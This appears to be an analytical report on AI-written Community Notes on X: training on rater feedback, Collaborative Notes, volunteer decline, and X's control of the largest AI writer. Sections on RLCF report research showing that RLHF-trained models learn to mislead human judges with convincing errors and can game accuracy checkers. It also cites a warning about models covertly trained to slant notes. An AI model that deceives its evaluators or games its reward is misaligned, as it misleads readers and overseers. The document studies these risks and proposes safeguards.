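Li and colleagues propose grouping notes on the same post that say nearly the same thing, and showing raters only a small, varied selection. Suppose a post attracts 30 ratings, split equally among six almost identical notes. Each note gets five, too few to become Helpful. If raters see only one of the six, and it gets all 30 ratings, it has a good chance of becoming Helpful. The gain would be smaller if the same people were willing to rate several versions.

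X already limits each AI writer to one note per post. That stops one account from flooding raters, but different accounts can still submit the same correction, and the Community Writer runs several accounts.

Before AI writers arrived, screening would have saved raters little time on ordinary posts. The vaccine posts that Wack and colleagues studied had an average of 1.15 proposed notes, and most had only one. Duplicates matter more on viral posts like those about James Talarico, which drew more than a hundred proposed notes. Screening those notes could save a lot of time, though it wouldn't resolve a political disagreement among the raters.

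Somebody also has to decide which note represents a group of similar notes. Keeping the first one would favour the fastest writer, usually the Community Writer, even if a later note had a better source. Software that compares wording could also treat two notes as duplicates even if one dates a video to 2018 and the other to 2019. Letting raters see all the group's sources and choose among them would be safer but would save less time.

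### Reusing approved notes

The same false claim often appears in many posts. NewsGuard's midterm sample averaged seven posts per claim. Li and colleagues suggest that a note approved on one post could be attached to others that make the same claim, perhaps with small edits.

At Purnell's average of 304 ratings per displayed AI note, approving separate notes on seven posts would take about 2,100 ratings. If raters approved one note and ten people then checked its match to each of the other six posts, the total would be 364. Checking a match is also easier than rating a note, because the rater only has to decide whether two posts make the same claim, which Meta already asks its contributors to do.

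A note written for one post may not fit a similar post, because the two can mean different things. An approved note might explain that a photograph of torn ballot envelopes shows routine disposal in one county. If someone posts the same photograph and names another county, the note addresses the wrong claim. A journalist may also post it to explain why the rumour is false, and a note beneath that post would wrongly suggest that the journalist was spreading the rumour. Li and colleagues warn that attaching notes where people see no need for them could damage trust in the whole system.

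They leave open how much a model may edit a note without new approval, whether readers should see that the note came from another post, and whether users should be able to reject a match without rejecting the note. The last option seems essential, because otherwise a sound note attached to the wrong post could collect Not Helpful ratings and disappear from the posts where it belongs.

Reuse also spreads mistakes. If raters approve a false note and software attaches it to a thousand posts, it misinforms the readers of all of them. Requiring more ratings before a note can be reused would reduce this risk and add little rating time per post, since each note would serve many posts. But software can reuse only notes that raters have approved, and the most divisive claims may have none.

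## How ratings and suggestions change what the model writes

A rating helps decide whether X shows a note, but it can also change what models write. Feedback from raters does this in three ways:

| Feedback | What it changes | Example on X |
|---|---|---|
| Past ratings used in training | Every note the model writes afterwards | CN Grok, one of the Community Writer's two drafting models |
| Ratings on a live note | Whether that note stays, disappears or gets a new version | The Deletion Model and the revision queues |
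| Written suggestions | The claims, sources or wording of that note | Collaborative Notes |

If raters dislike a model's note about the torn ballot envelopes because its source is weak, software can delete the note within minutes. If a rater mentions that the county has published a statement, a model can link to it in a new version. Months later, developers may use those ratings, along with many others, to train a model that cites stronger sources on every subject. Mistakes in training can do more damage than a bad edit because they can affect notes on thousands of posts instead of one.

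### How RLCF turns ratings into training

Reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) is an adaptation of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots to give answers that people prefer. RLHF often relies on a small group of people who compare pairs of answers. Li and colleagues want to use the ratings of the whole community instead, in four steps:

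1. Developers train a *reward model* on past ratings to predict how different types of rater would judge a draft.
2. The language model writes several drafts for a post, and the reward model predicts the ratings for each.
3. The scoring formula converts the predicted ratings into an expected helpfulness score.
4. Training adjusts the language model so that drafts with high scores become more likely, and the process repeats on other posts.

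The simulated jury in Supernotes performs the first three steps, but it only picks the best draft. RLCF would change the model that writes the drafts. RLCF needs predicted ratings because volunteers couldn't supply enough real ones. Eight drafts on each of 10,000 posts, with ten ratings per draft, would take 800,000 ratings.

Suppose the model writes two drafts about the torn envelopes. The bland one gives the county's statement that staff had already counted the ballots. The more informative one adds an explanation of how officials check the count and mentions that a court rejected the same claim two years earlier. The reward model predicts that some right-leaning raters will see the extra material as an attempt to persuade them, as raters did when DiResta's midterm bot added background on voter fraud.

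To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes a baseline of 0.5, equally lenient raters, and viewpoints of −1 for raters on the left and +1 for raters on the right. It also ignores the penalty on large values.

| Draft | Predicted rating, left | Predicted rating, right | Note factor | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Informative | 0.95 | 0.55 | −0.20 | 0.25 |

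The formula gives the informative draft a rating of 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.95 from raters on the left and 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.55 from raters on the right. The bland draft gets the higher reward. If two-thirds of the raters leaned left, the informative draft would have the higher average rating (0.82 against 0.80), but the bland draft would still get the higher reward.

A gap of 0.05 seems too small to matter, but training can magnify it. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting away from how it wrote before training. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best balance between reward and drift gives

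odds of the bland draft after training = odds before training × e^(score gap ÷ β)

Suppose the model originally wrote the two drafts equally often. With β at 0.05, the odds of the bland draft become e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, so the model writes it 73% of the time. With β at 0.01, the odds become e⁵, or about 148 to 1, and the model writes the informative draft less than 1% of the time.

Li and colleagues expect this result if developers only maximise the predicted score. They also worry that a mass of uniform notes would devalue the more expressive ones that people write. The bland draft can still be the right choice for a given post, since half the readers may dismiss the fuller one. But choosing it for every post does harm, because readers sometimes need the detail it leaves out.

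### What X has disclosed about CN Grok

Among models that write notes for X, CN Grok is the clearest example of training on community feedback. Miller and colleagues explain that it had extra training on Community Notes data to improve its research, judgement and presentation, and that this training used "inputs about what people previously found helpful".

That description could fit several methods. Developers might have shown the model approved notes to imitate, or rewarded it for drafts with high predicted scores, as in RLCF. Miller and colleagues don't say which method they used, what the reward was if there was one, or how many notes and ratings they used in training. They leave out the same details about the Helpfulness Rejector's training. Without these details, it is too early to call CN Grok a test of RLCF.

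X has been more open about the rest of the Community Writer. It has released the full prompts for both drafting models and all four rejectors, along with the training code for the Notable Post Model, the Deletion Model, and ClaimOpinion, the classifier that picks among drafts. CN Grok's prompt is short because training replaced much of the instruction, so outsiders can learn less about how CN Grok writes from its prompt than they can about Grok 4.20 from its longer one.

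Miller and colleagues don't report whether the extra training made the notes better. The Community Writer's overall success doesn't show this, because it also depends on which posts the system chooses and which drafts it holds back. X may already have data for a better comparison. On a random 10% of posts, the Community Writer could submit a note from Grok 4.20 alongside the one from CN Grok, so the same raters could judge both. But the two models had different prompts, and each note had already passed the rejectors. Giving both models the same prompt and rating a sample of unfiltered drafts would isolate the effect of training.

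Even without CN Grok, the Community Writer would favour notes that raters are likely to approve, because ClaimOpinion and the Helpfulness Rejector select for them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and 20 of the wrong ones are especially convincing. A filter that keeps the 120 most convincing drafts could keep all 20, raising the share of wrong notes from 10% to 17%. If accurate drafts usually look more convincing, the filter would lower the share instead.

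Training needs closer checking than selection because it can make convincing errors more common, while selection only chooses among drafts the models already produce.

### Revising and withdrawing live notes

Ratings affect a live note much sooner than they affect training. Miller and colleagues trained the Deletion Model on up to ten snapshots of each past note, spread over the note's first 30 ratings, so that it could withdraw notes based on a few early ratings.

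The Community Writer can also try to replace a note that hasn't reached Helpful status. In June 2026, its revision queues handled 37,388 posts. The models wrote drafts for 35,993 of them, but the system submitted a new note on only 1,363. Of those 1,363 posts, 78 ended up with a Helpful note, or about one for every 480 posts in the queues.

Most drafts probably offered too little that was new. The Revision Rejector checks for additions of a new claim, a better source or a stronger argument, and for cuts that make the note more focused or more correct. It also compares the wording of the two notes, ignoring their links. Rejecting drafts that change too little keeps raters from having to judge the same correction twice. Of the posts that did get a revised note, 5.7% ended up with a Helpful one, compared with 8% to 10% for first attempts in the main feeds. Some drop is expected because a first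 note had not yet succeeded on these posts.

These revisions use little of the raters' feedback. A note enters the queue because it lacks Helpful status, and the models then repeat the research and drafting. Miller and colleagues don't mention giving the models the reasons that raters ticked, so if many raters had marked the first note's source as unreliable, the next draft could still cite it.

### Keeping lessons without retraining

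A system can also learn from past notes by storing and consulting them later. The Community Writer's Recent Context Rejector does this in a limited way. It can block a repeated mistake but can't give the drafting models guidance on how to write a better note.

EvoNote, the system that Fu and colleagues built for health posts, stores advice on how to write the next note. To check whether lessons from old notes would be useful, they first examined 4,874 health notes that raters had marked Helpful. The same kinds of misleading claim kept recurring, such as a distorted account of how a treatment works or a correlation presented as a cause. In one case, a Helpful note had corrected such a claim by checking the context of a quotation. Later notes on similar posts skipped that check, and raters marked them Not Helpful.

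After EvoNote finishes a note, a judge model reviews the analysis of the claim, the searches, the evidence and the text. It assesses whether readers can understand the note and act on it safely, and whether the note helps them interpret the risk and handles uncertainty honestly. Another model turns the review into short lessons. Each lesson specifies when it applies, what to do, and whether to use it while analysing the claim, gathering evidence or writing.

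If EvoNote mishandles a statistic, for example, it might store a lesson to check the original source, the denominator and the context whenever a post relies on a number. For the next post, it retrieves the lessons whose triggers share the most words with a summary of the case. This simple method could miss a relevant lesson that uses different words. Because the lessons are stored separately and the underlying model never changes, developers can read a bad lesson and delete it, which is easier than removing an unwanted behavior from a trained model.

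In Fu and colleagues' test, a model judge preferred EvoNote's notes to the human-written ones in 89.6% of cases. That result is less impressive given that raters had marked half of the human notes in the test set Not Helpful. If EvoNote beat all of those, it would need to beat only about 79% of the Helpful ones to reach the same total, though that would still be a good result. In a separate set of posts whose notes had no verdict, the model judge rated 82.0% of EvoNote's notes helpful.

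The larger problem is that the final judge compared notes on the same four qualities that EvoNote's lessons aim to improve. The judge's verdicts aren't arbitrary, since its overall preference matched the majority of human evaluators 91% of the time in a blind check. But EvoNote's feedback also came from a model instead of X's raters. The experiment suggests that stored lessons can help a model satisfy a judge with known criteria, but it doesn't show how a mixed crowd would respond.

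### What people suggest on Collaborative Notes

In Collaborative Notes, Grok drafts a note when a contributor requests one. At the launch, only contributors with top writer status could do so, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). Grok reads the post, its comments, any media and any existing notes before writing the draft. Other contributors then rate it and can suggest, in their own words, changes for Grok to make.

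To decide whether to replace the draft, X's system considers whether the story has changed, whether it should adopt any suggestions, and whether the new version would differ enough. It replaces a Not Helpful version readily but needs a very strong reason to change a Helpful one, unless that note turns out to be inaccurate. It tells contributors whether it accepted their suggestions. After two weeks without changes, the note's status becomes final.

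De and colleagues analysed every Collaborative Note up to May 5, 2026. Their data contain 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Only about 5% of this feedback is written suggestions. Two researchers developed categories for the suggestions from a sample, and GPT-5.5 sorted the rest. GPT-5.5 agreed with the two researchers on the purpose of a suggestion almost as well as they agreed with each other.

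| Purpose of the suggestion | Share of suggestions | Estimated change in helpfulness score after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge a claim in the note | 40.1% | +0.085 |
| Comment on the programme's rules or whether a note is needed | 21.4% | +0.086 |
| Add or request context | 15.7% | Positive, but could be chance |
| Criticise a source | 7.3% | Positive, but could be chance |
| Express a personal opinion or value | 6.7% | Not reported |
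| Object to the use of AI | 4.8% | Not reported |
| Improve wording or format | 4.1% | +0.081 |

Almost half of the suggestions contained nothing verifiable. One person asked why the note was defending a paedophile, which gives a model nothing to look up. But another explained that a video came from October 2024 and named the person who filmed it, which Grok could use even without a link.

De and colleagues checked which suggestions Grok had adopted by giving another version of Grok the old note, the new note and the suggestion. They used the same prompt as X's own system, which answers "no" when in doubt, so they may have missed some adopted suggestions. Among 7,004 suggestions, Grok had adopted 37.7% of those that criticised a source and 31.3% of those about wording, but only 4% of the objections to AI and 1.2% of the value judgements. These figures don't match the paper's abstract, where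 factual corrections and added context are listed as the most likely to be adopted.

Among the suggestions, source criticism had the highest adoption rate, but its link with a higher score could be due to chance. Challenges to the note's claims had a clearer benefit, with an estimated gain of 0.085, about a fifth of the 0.40 a note needs. That gain would raise a draft from 0.30 to 0.385, which is still too low.

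The gain for comments about rules is harder to interpret. Many of these comments say that the post needs no note, and a model can't follow that advice by rewriting the note. The few that Grok could adopt were probably more specific than the rest.

### Why the gains are uncertain

The estimates in the table come from only 285 revisions, roughly 3% of the about 8,500 made to the 10,600 posts. De and colleagues could include a revision only if the versions before and after it both had a calculated score and Grok had adopted at least one suggestion. The posts that qualified probably attracted more attention than most.

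Because Grok had adopted something from the suggestions in all 285 cases, the regression can compare types of suggestion but can't show that revising with suggestions works better than revising without them. The separate comparison of first and last versions comes closer to answering that question. The last version scored significantly higher, and De and colleagues take this as evidence that human feedback improves the notes. The best version also scored higher than the first, but that is weak evidence, because the highest of several uncertain scores will usually exceed the first.

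Some of the improvement may also be luck. A draft with few ratings can score low by chance, and the next version will then tend to score higher even if the text is no better. The regression is consistent with this, predicting that a draft that starts 0.20 below another will gain 0.134 more, which leaves them 0.066 apart. De and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak notes having more room to improve. Both explanations could be true, and X could separate them by resubmitting some drafts unchanged as a comparison.

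Notes with seven or more versions improved more than those with two or three, and De and colleagues conclude that sustained revision causes the improvement. But popular posts attract both more suggestions and more ratings, and additional ratings alone raise the score of a well-liked note. Notes with more versions might therefore improve more even if each revision contributed little.

Who makes the suggestion also seems to matter. Revisions gained 0.037 more when one of the people behind the adopted suggestions had rated an above-average number of Collaborative Notes, and 0.034 less when one of them had an extreme viewpoint. Long membership and permission to write notes made no clear difference, so X could invite newer contributors to make suggestions without an obvious loss of quality.

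### Why so few Collaborative Notes appear

1.8% of Collaborative Notes reached Helpful, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. De and colleagues don't make clear whether the 1.8% is a share of versions or of posts. If it is a share of versions, about 345 versions reached Helpful, and at most about 3% of posts could have a Helpful note, which is still lower than the other two rates.

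The most obvious reason is a lack of raters. The median Collaborative Note had five raters across all its versions, half the practical minimum for Helpful status, compared with 12 for notes by AI alone and 23 for notes by people alone. Writing a suggestion takes more effort than choosing a rating, and De and colleagues think that being expected to write one may put people off. Some contributors also reject the idea of AI notes.

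Revision makes the shortage worse, because X's scoring treats each version as a new note. On average, 40.9% of the people who rated the first version also rated the second, and only 21.7% rated the fifth. If ten people rate the first version, about four will rate the second, which then needs about six new raters to reach ten.

De and colleagues suggest carrying over some of the earlier ratings. Suppose ten people give a draft an average rating of 0.5, and the four who return raise theirs from 0.5 to 0.7. The system could assume that the other six would have raised theirs by the same amount, so the new version would start with the equivalent of ten ratings instead of four. This could overestimate the new version's rating if the people who return are mostly those whose suggestions Grok adopted. To check, X would have to ask the missing raters for their ratings and compare them with the estimates.

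People who rate Collaborative Notes had given an average of 936 ratings, compared with 252 for raters of other notes, and 83% had earned permission to write notes. Their viewpoints were also more polarised, which makes agreement between the two sides harder to reach.

The comparison of success rates is also partly unfair, because Collaborative Notes tend to cover different posts from other notes. On 76.5% of the 10,600 posts, nobody had proposed any other kind of note. These posts may have been harder to correct, or fewer people may have seen them. When a Collaborative Note succeeded, it was the only kind of Helpful note on the post 65.9% of the time. The feature adds some coverage that X would otherwise lack, despite its low success rate.

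X's Keith Coleman told Engadget that the feature offers "continuous learning from community feedback", and that X might extend suggestions to other AI writers. Revising a note doesn't by itself teach the model anything for the next post. Suggestions could be valuable for training because they explain what was wrong with a note, whereas a rating only records that somebody disliked it. Miller and colleagues don't mention suggestions in their account of CN Grok's training.

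### When approval rewards convincing errors

A third draft about the torn envelopes says the photograph dates from 2018. This is false, but it seems to settle the question, and the cited page looks relevant. The reward model predicts a rating of 0.85 on both the left and the right, which gives the draft a score of 0.35. That is higher than the earlier bland draft (0.30) and informative draft (0.25), so training makes the model write more notes like the false one.

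If raters sometimes approve convincing errors, a reward model trained on their ratings will predict that approval, and the drafting model will learn to write whatever gets approved, including convincing errors, even if nobody intends it. Better raters would reduce the problem but wouldn't remove it as long as they still approved some errors.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this mechanism in earlier models, using questions and programming tasks whose answers a computer could check. The researchers trained a model with human feedback methods, then had experts judge its answers from before and after training. They measured how often the answers were correct, how often the experts approved them, how often the experts were mistaken, and how often they approved a wrong answer. For the last measure, they used only tasks that both versions had got wrong, so that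 neither had an easier set.

Suppose training raised correct answers from 50 to 52 in 100 but approved answers from 55 to 70. Most of the extra approval would have gone to wrong answers. The experiment tested for this pattern, in which approval rises much more than correctness and judges make more mistakes. The reported results show that training produced it on both kinds of task.

Later research has looked for ways to reduce such effects. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) cites the experiment as evidence that deception can survive training on human feedback, and applies reinforcement learning to whole conversations to reduce it. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce deception or contribute to it, depending on what developers reward. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) appears from its title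 to address similar effects.

Unlike in the 2024 experiment, many people can judge the same note on Community Notes, and they can open its sources, which could help. But a computer can't check most notes automatically, so developers wouldn't see if approval rose and correctness didn't. Miller and colleagues report how often raters approved the Community Writer's notes, which isn't enough to tell whether CN Grok writes more accurately or only more convincingly.

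### How to keep the reward honest

Using raters with varied views gives some protection against errors that please only one side. Suppose a fourth draft makes a false claim that flatters the left, and the predicted ratings are 0.95 on the left and 0.45 on the right. Its bridging score is 0.20, lower than any of the others. A reward based only on left-leaning raters would have scored it the same as the informative draft. The bridging score does nothing to discourage the false date, however, because both sides believe it.

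The protection also depends on how accurate the predictions are. Real right-leaning raters might notice problems that the reward model fails to detect, and training would push the drafting model towards drafts with those problems. Developers could reduce this by regularly collecting real ratings on the model's newest drafts and retraining the reward model on them, though this would use some of the raters' limited time.

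To keep notes from becoming uniform, Li and colleagues propose rewarding drafts for an unusual style, framing or line of research, using notes by people as examples. A bonus of 0.06 would raise the informative draft's reward to 0.31, above the bland draft's. But if the draft with the false date were just as unusual, the same bonus would raise its reward to 0.41, so the bonus is useful only if something else removes false drafts.

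X's current checks may reduce variety. Before it publishes a Collaborative Note, the system rejects drafts that are stylistically unusual or look like spam. This probably removes a lot of bad writing, but it would also remove some of the experiments that Li and colleagues want to encourage. They also suggest adjusting the scoring algorithm so that the polish of model-written notes doesn't count for more than the substance of human ones. Nobody has yet worked out how the algorithm could separate polish from substance.

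The reward could include an accuracy check, for example by subtracting points when a model finds that a source doesn't support the note. This would discourage many errors. But suppose the checker catches 90% of false drafts and misses those that cite a long PDF it can't read properly. Training would then favour false drafts that cite long PDFs, and the checker would catch a smaller share of false drafts even though it hadn't changed.

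At least one check should therefore not be part of the reward. Fact-checkers could examine a random sample of notes without telling the developers which errors they found until training had ended. The developers could then use the result to decide whether to release the model. If they retrained it on the same sample until it passed, they would need a new sample, because the old one would have become part of the training.

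X could start with the posts on which the Community Writer submitted notes from both CN Grok and Grok 4.20. If raters preferred CN Grok's notes and fact-checkers found them at least as accurate, that would support the extra training. If raters preferred them but fact-checkers found more errors in them, X would have reason to change the training before using more ratings.

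## Who still takes part and who controls the drafting

Training on ratings works only while volunteers keep supplying them, and the programme's loss of writers was already speeding up before models joined. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported in 2025 that almost 1.3 million people had enrolled and more than 280,000 had written at least one note. But only 30,000 to 40,000 people wrote a note in a typical month of 2024, and the monthly number mostly fell in 2025.

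Indicator's Alexios Mantzarlis studied this with Zahra Arjmandi-Lari and Tom Stafford in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). Of the people who wrote notes in the first half of 2023, 46% were still active a year later and 29% two years later. Newer writers have tended to leave sooner:

| Who stayed | Earlier group | Later group |
|---|---|---|
| Still active six months after a first note | 63% (first note in early 2023) | 44% (late 2024) |
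| Wrote another note within four months | 67% (January 2024) | 54% (February 2025) |

All of these people had stayed or left by the summer of 2025, and X admitted the first AI writer that September, so model-written notes can't explain the decline up to that point. Over the period as a whole, the programme still gained more writers than it lost, probably because X kept opening it to more countries in 2023 and 2024.

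Mantzarlis and his co-authors suspected that people give up when nobody sees their notes. They compared writers whose first note scored just above 0.40, the threshold for Helpful, with writers whose first note scored just below it. Notes with such similar scores should be about equally good, so the main difference is whether X displayed them. Having a first note displayed made a person 5% more likely to write another. Indicator warned that AI writers could discourage more people because they add notes but no ratings, so more volunteers' notes might go unpublished.

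That effect looks too small to explain much of the decline. The share of notes that reached Helpful fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, so about five more writers in every hundred didn't get that rating. Even if the 5% means five percentage points, this would lower the share who write again by only a quarter of a point, while the actual fall was 13 points. Repeated failure may discourage people more than one hidden note does, but the comparison can't measure that.

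There is no sign yet that AI writers have displaced volunteers' notes. Excluding notes that call a post accurate, as Indicator's 8.2% figure also does, roughly 10.9% of human notes in Purnell's data became Helpful.

### Whether models replace volunteers

Purnell concludes that AI writers add to human effort instead of displacing it. AI accounts wrote 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026, while human accounts continued to write between about 54,000 and 70,000 a month. But the data include no months before the first AI writer, and they end when AI accounts wrote only 12.7% of notes. The number of human writers could also fall while the number of notes stays stable, since 20,000 people writing three notes each produce as many as 30,000 people writing two.

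Some of the notes counted as human also come from software, because Purnell counts as AI only the accounts that enrolled through X's interface for AI writers. The Columbia Journalism Review found an account outside that interface that had written more than 50,000 notes in a year, warning users about deceptive sites. At that pace, it would supply 6–8% of the monthly human total. Indicator traced the most active contributor to Web3 Antivirus, a security startup that automatically posts notes on cryptocurrency scams. That contributor may be the account the Review found.

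X's evidence comes from individual posts rather than monthly totals. Miller and colleagues found that both models and people had proposed notes on only 28% of the posts with a Helpful note, so they do mostly cover different posts. Models had a Helpful note on 59% of all the posts, which means they had one on about 60% of the shared posts. But we can't tell from these figures what volunteers would have written without the models.

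People may also have stopped writing notes because they could ask a chatbot instead. Indicator reports that 447,083 posts tagged Grok to check somebody else's claim between March and September 2025. X also uses such questions to help choose which posts it offers to AI writers. If a volunteer switches from writing notes to asking Grok, the number of human notes falls and AI writers get more posts to work on. On a chart, it would look as if AI writers had displaced the volunteer, even if the volunteer had never seen a model-written note.

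X could tell these explanations apart by withholding a random sample of posts from AI writers for a few hours, then comparing how often volunteers wrote notes on those posts and on the others. If volunteers wrote notes on 35 of every 100 withheld posts but only 20 of every 100 others, models would be displacing human notes on 15 posts in every 100. If the two rates were equal, models would be adding notes that nobody else was going to write.

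The experiment wouldn't detect people who had already left the programme for good. To test whether models caused them to leave, researchers could compare departures across languages. AI writers received only English posts during Li and Bakker's study, which ended in January 2026, but the Community Writer now drafts in the language of the post. If English-language writers began leaving faster in late 2025, and writers in other languages did so only once models began drafting in their languages, the models would be the likely cause. If departures continued at the old pace in every language, the earlier decline would be the better explanation.

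Meta does not plan to let AI writers submit notes, according to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a 2026 opinion that Meta requested from the Oversight Board. Contributors may use AI to help write a note, but a person must submit it and counts as its author. If Meta's volunteers drop out at the same rate as X's, AI writers are probably not the main reason volunteers are leaving X's program. Meta has promised to publish data comparable to X's, but gave the Board only a confidential set of general figures.

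The system depends even more on raters than on writers, but none of these studies tracks the number of active raters over time. Enrolment had reached 1.41 million by March 2026, but that includes everyone who signed up and then lost interest. Miller and colleagues suggest that AI writers could help keep raters, because it is satisfying to rate a note that X then displays, but they give no retention figures to support this.

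But volunteers may instead rate less. Purnell points out that the only real reward for rating is the right to write notes. That right is worth less to volunteers if a model has usually written the note before they arrive.

### From thousands of writers to eight accounts

A minority of volunteers always wrote most of the successful notes. Indicator reports that in 2024 the top 1% of writers produced almost a third of all Helpful notes and the top 7.5% produced half. At least 30,000 people were active, so that 7.5% was more than 2,000 people. But in the first three weeks of May 2026, by Indicator's count, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes on display.

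The change took less than a year. In autumn 2025 the AI account Zesty Walnut Grackle led Indicator's ranking with 174 Helpful notes, against 105 for the most successful volunteer. It led because it made more attempts, 1,143 to the volunteer's 443. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, put the AI share at about 22.9% in February and expected it to reach half by December, but it did so in May.

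At first nobody outside X seemed to know who ran the accounts, which have bird-themed pseudonyms like everyone else's. Indicator wrote in May that power over notes was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Purnell said that the operators were unknown, but also that the most productive ones were small, often individuals. The second claim supported an argument that state AI laws would burden people who have no compliance staff.

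The paper by Miller and colleagues in September 2026 found that X's own Community Writer, which runs from several accounts, wrote 52% of all Helpful notes in June. DiResta reported in October that X runs the six dominant AI writers. Hobbyists and researchers, including Nathan Young and Li and Bakker, still take part, but they supply a small part of the output. Purnell's argument about state laws loses its best example, since the largest operator is a big company with lawyers.

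The May and June figures cover different weeks, so they don't prove that X ran most of Indicator's eight accounts. Anyone can check this against the code X released, which lists the accounts X's writer has used. Miller and colleagues count 19 AI accounts still active, including X's own. If six of those are X's, the other 13 belong to other operators.

Purnell worried that a few operators could give notes a consistent slant, or that readers would lose many corrections if some of them dropped out. Eight separate operators would be unlikely to fail together, but six accounts that share the same models and filters will tend to make the same mistakes, and X could switch them all off on the same day. Volunteers might eventually fill the gap, but not quickly if many had left by then.

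### X's double role

X writes the scoring formula, sets the admission test and quotas for AI writers, and decides which posts they can retrieve. The people who do this work at SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok, and also built the largest AI writer. Because they control both that writer and the feeds of posts, they paused changes to both together in June to measure the system.

This can be a problem even if nobody cheats. If the team considered changing the formula to favour notes with a neutral tone and several links, the Community Writer would do well, the number of Helpful notes would rise, and the change would look like an improvement. A team without its own writer might ask sooner whether the extra notes were any better. Keith Coleman, who runs the programme, cited the growing number of AI notes on display to Indicator as evidence that people clearly value them, but that number depends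 on rules his team sets.

X says its own AI writer, the Community Writer, gets no special treatment. Miller and colleagues explain that it runs outside SpaceXAI's internal infrastructure, uses only the public interface, and faces the same admission test, quotas and scoring as any other AI writer. The code and the data on notes and ratings are open.

This is a good answer on scoring, because outsiders can run the formula on the published ratings and check whether each note got the right status. The results also don't look rigged. Among notes with enough ratings, the Community Writer has a higher Helpful rate than other AI writers, but the difference is only just significant (p = 0.037). The Community Writer seems to dominate mainly because it writes so many notes.

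Outsiders can't tell from open data whether the rules are fair. Rerunning the formula would confirm that a note scored 0.41, but not whether 0.40 is the right threshold. Outsiders also depend on X to keep publishing the data, and Silverman and Mantzarlis mention that publication sometimes pauses without explanation.

The quotas are less equal than they seem, because the maximum of 500 notes a day applies to each account. In June the Community Writer submitted notes about 40,050 times in 28 days, counting second attempts and revisions. That is an average of about 1,430 a day, so it needed at least three accounts. Spread evenly over six accounts, that is about 240 a day each, which X's rule allows at a hit rate of just under 16%. Miller and colleagues say the extra accounts let them test new features while keeping a reliable system running, and other developers can apparently run several accounts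 too. But a limit that developers can multiply by opening accounts does little to stop one of them from dominating. X could set the limit per developer instead.

Access to posts also favours writers that are already large. To get the biggest feed or see ratings as they arrive, a writer needs at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes in 90 days. With a hit rate of 5%, a writer may submit 15 notes a day and would reach about 68 (15 × 90 × 0.05), too few to qualify. At 6%, it may submit 22 a day and would reach about 119, so the bar is not very high for a developer who uses the full quota every day. Most developers don't reach it or don't try. AI writers other than X's submit 95% of their notes on posts from the two smallest feeds. Without live ratings, they can't copy the Community Writer's practice of deleting a note after a few bad ratings.

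### Who may train on the notes

The most serious inequality is in who may train models on X's data. X trained both CN Grok and the Helpfulness Rejector on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues mention in a footnote that X prohibits others from using its interfaces or content to fine-tune or train "a foundation or frontier model".

On that wording, an outside developer couldn't train an open language model on posts and notes from X to write better corrections. It's unclear from the footnote whether the ban covers small classifiers or the note data that anyone can download from X. A developer could perhaps still include old notes in a prompt as examples, but X evidently thinks training is worth the effort. Miller and colleagues don't mention releasing the weights of the specially trained Grok models, so others can copy the Community Writer's design but not two of its main parts.

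X has an ordinary commercial reason for the ban, since competitors would like to train chatbots on its data. An exception for models that only write notes would still protect that interest and would give other AI writers the same chance. Without that exception, the description "the same public interface" is true but leaves out a large advantage.

Renée DiResta and Mantzarlis told the Oversight Board that writing and rating notes is unpaid "data labor" from which platforms benefit. Their comment was about Meta, but it describes CN Grok rather well. X trained a model on the notes that volunteers had rated helpful, and the model now competes with them for the posts worth correcting. Many volunteers may not mind if they just want false posts to carry a correction, but X hasn't reported asking them.

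Miller and colleagues admit that they don't account for differences in cost or feed size when they compare their writer with others, and they plan a forum for direct comparisons. The forum would be more convincing if somebody outside X ran it. Outsiders could also test for the bias readers are most likely to suspect, which is that X's accounts propose notes on Elon Musk's posts, or on claims about his companies, less often than other AI writers with access to the same posts. The public data allow this test because they identify the post behind each note.

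### Coordinated raters and fake accounts

X's strongest defence is that people still decide which notes appear, but the strength of that defence depends on how reliable the raters are. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* found in simulations that the scoring formula is very sensitive to biased rating. The Oversight Board cites research on X's system in which 5–20% of raters acting in bad faith could suppress helpful notes they targeted.

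Suppressing a note is easier than getting one displayed, because opposition from one side can be enough. Indicator reported what may be the first documented case of this in politics. A coordinated group appears to have reduced the number of visible notes on 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and others tied to the Conservative Party. Nobody has established who was behind it.

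A coordinated group has more influence over a note when fewer other people rate it. Four coordinated accounts are 8% of the raters on a note with 50 ratings, but 40% on a note with ten. The number of ratings per note can fall because volunteers leave or because models draft more notes for the same volunteers to rate.

The Board expects AI to make such campaigns cheaper, because AI agents can create and run accounts in large numbers. Meta requires contributors to have an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication, and it admits them gradually and at random. Meta told the Board that it had found no coordinated abuse so far. The Board wasn't satisfied that these safeguards match the scale of the threat. It also noted that a note on Meta's platforms can still lose its status for two weeks after it appears, which gives hostile raters time to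 remove it.

The Board is more sceptical of AI writers than X is. It warns that somebody could train a model to subtly favour certain narratives while appearing neutral, and that models trained on similar data could crowd out minority views. Honest raters with varied opinions offer some protection against slanted notes, but less against the loss of minority views, because they can only choose among the notes they are given.

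X doesn't let declared AI writers rate notes, but an automated account posing as a person could still do so. With enough of these accounts, models could both write and approve notes while the public data still recorded the verdict as human. Automated ratings are harder to detect than bad notes because a rating contains no text to examine, and X can't demand much more proof of identity without driving away volunteers who want to stay anonymous.

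Purnell proposes openly allowing AI raters. Several models, each trained to represent a different political outlook, would make a first assessment. Their ratings would be clearly labelled and count for less than people's. Declared AI raters would be easier to audit than hidden ones, and they would relieve the shortage of ratings. But judging by current practice, X would probably build them, and would then be helping to judge its own notes.

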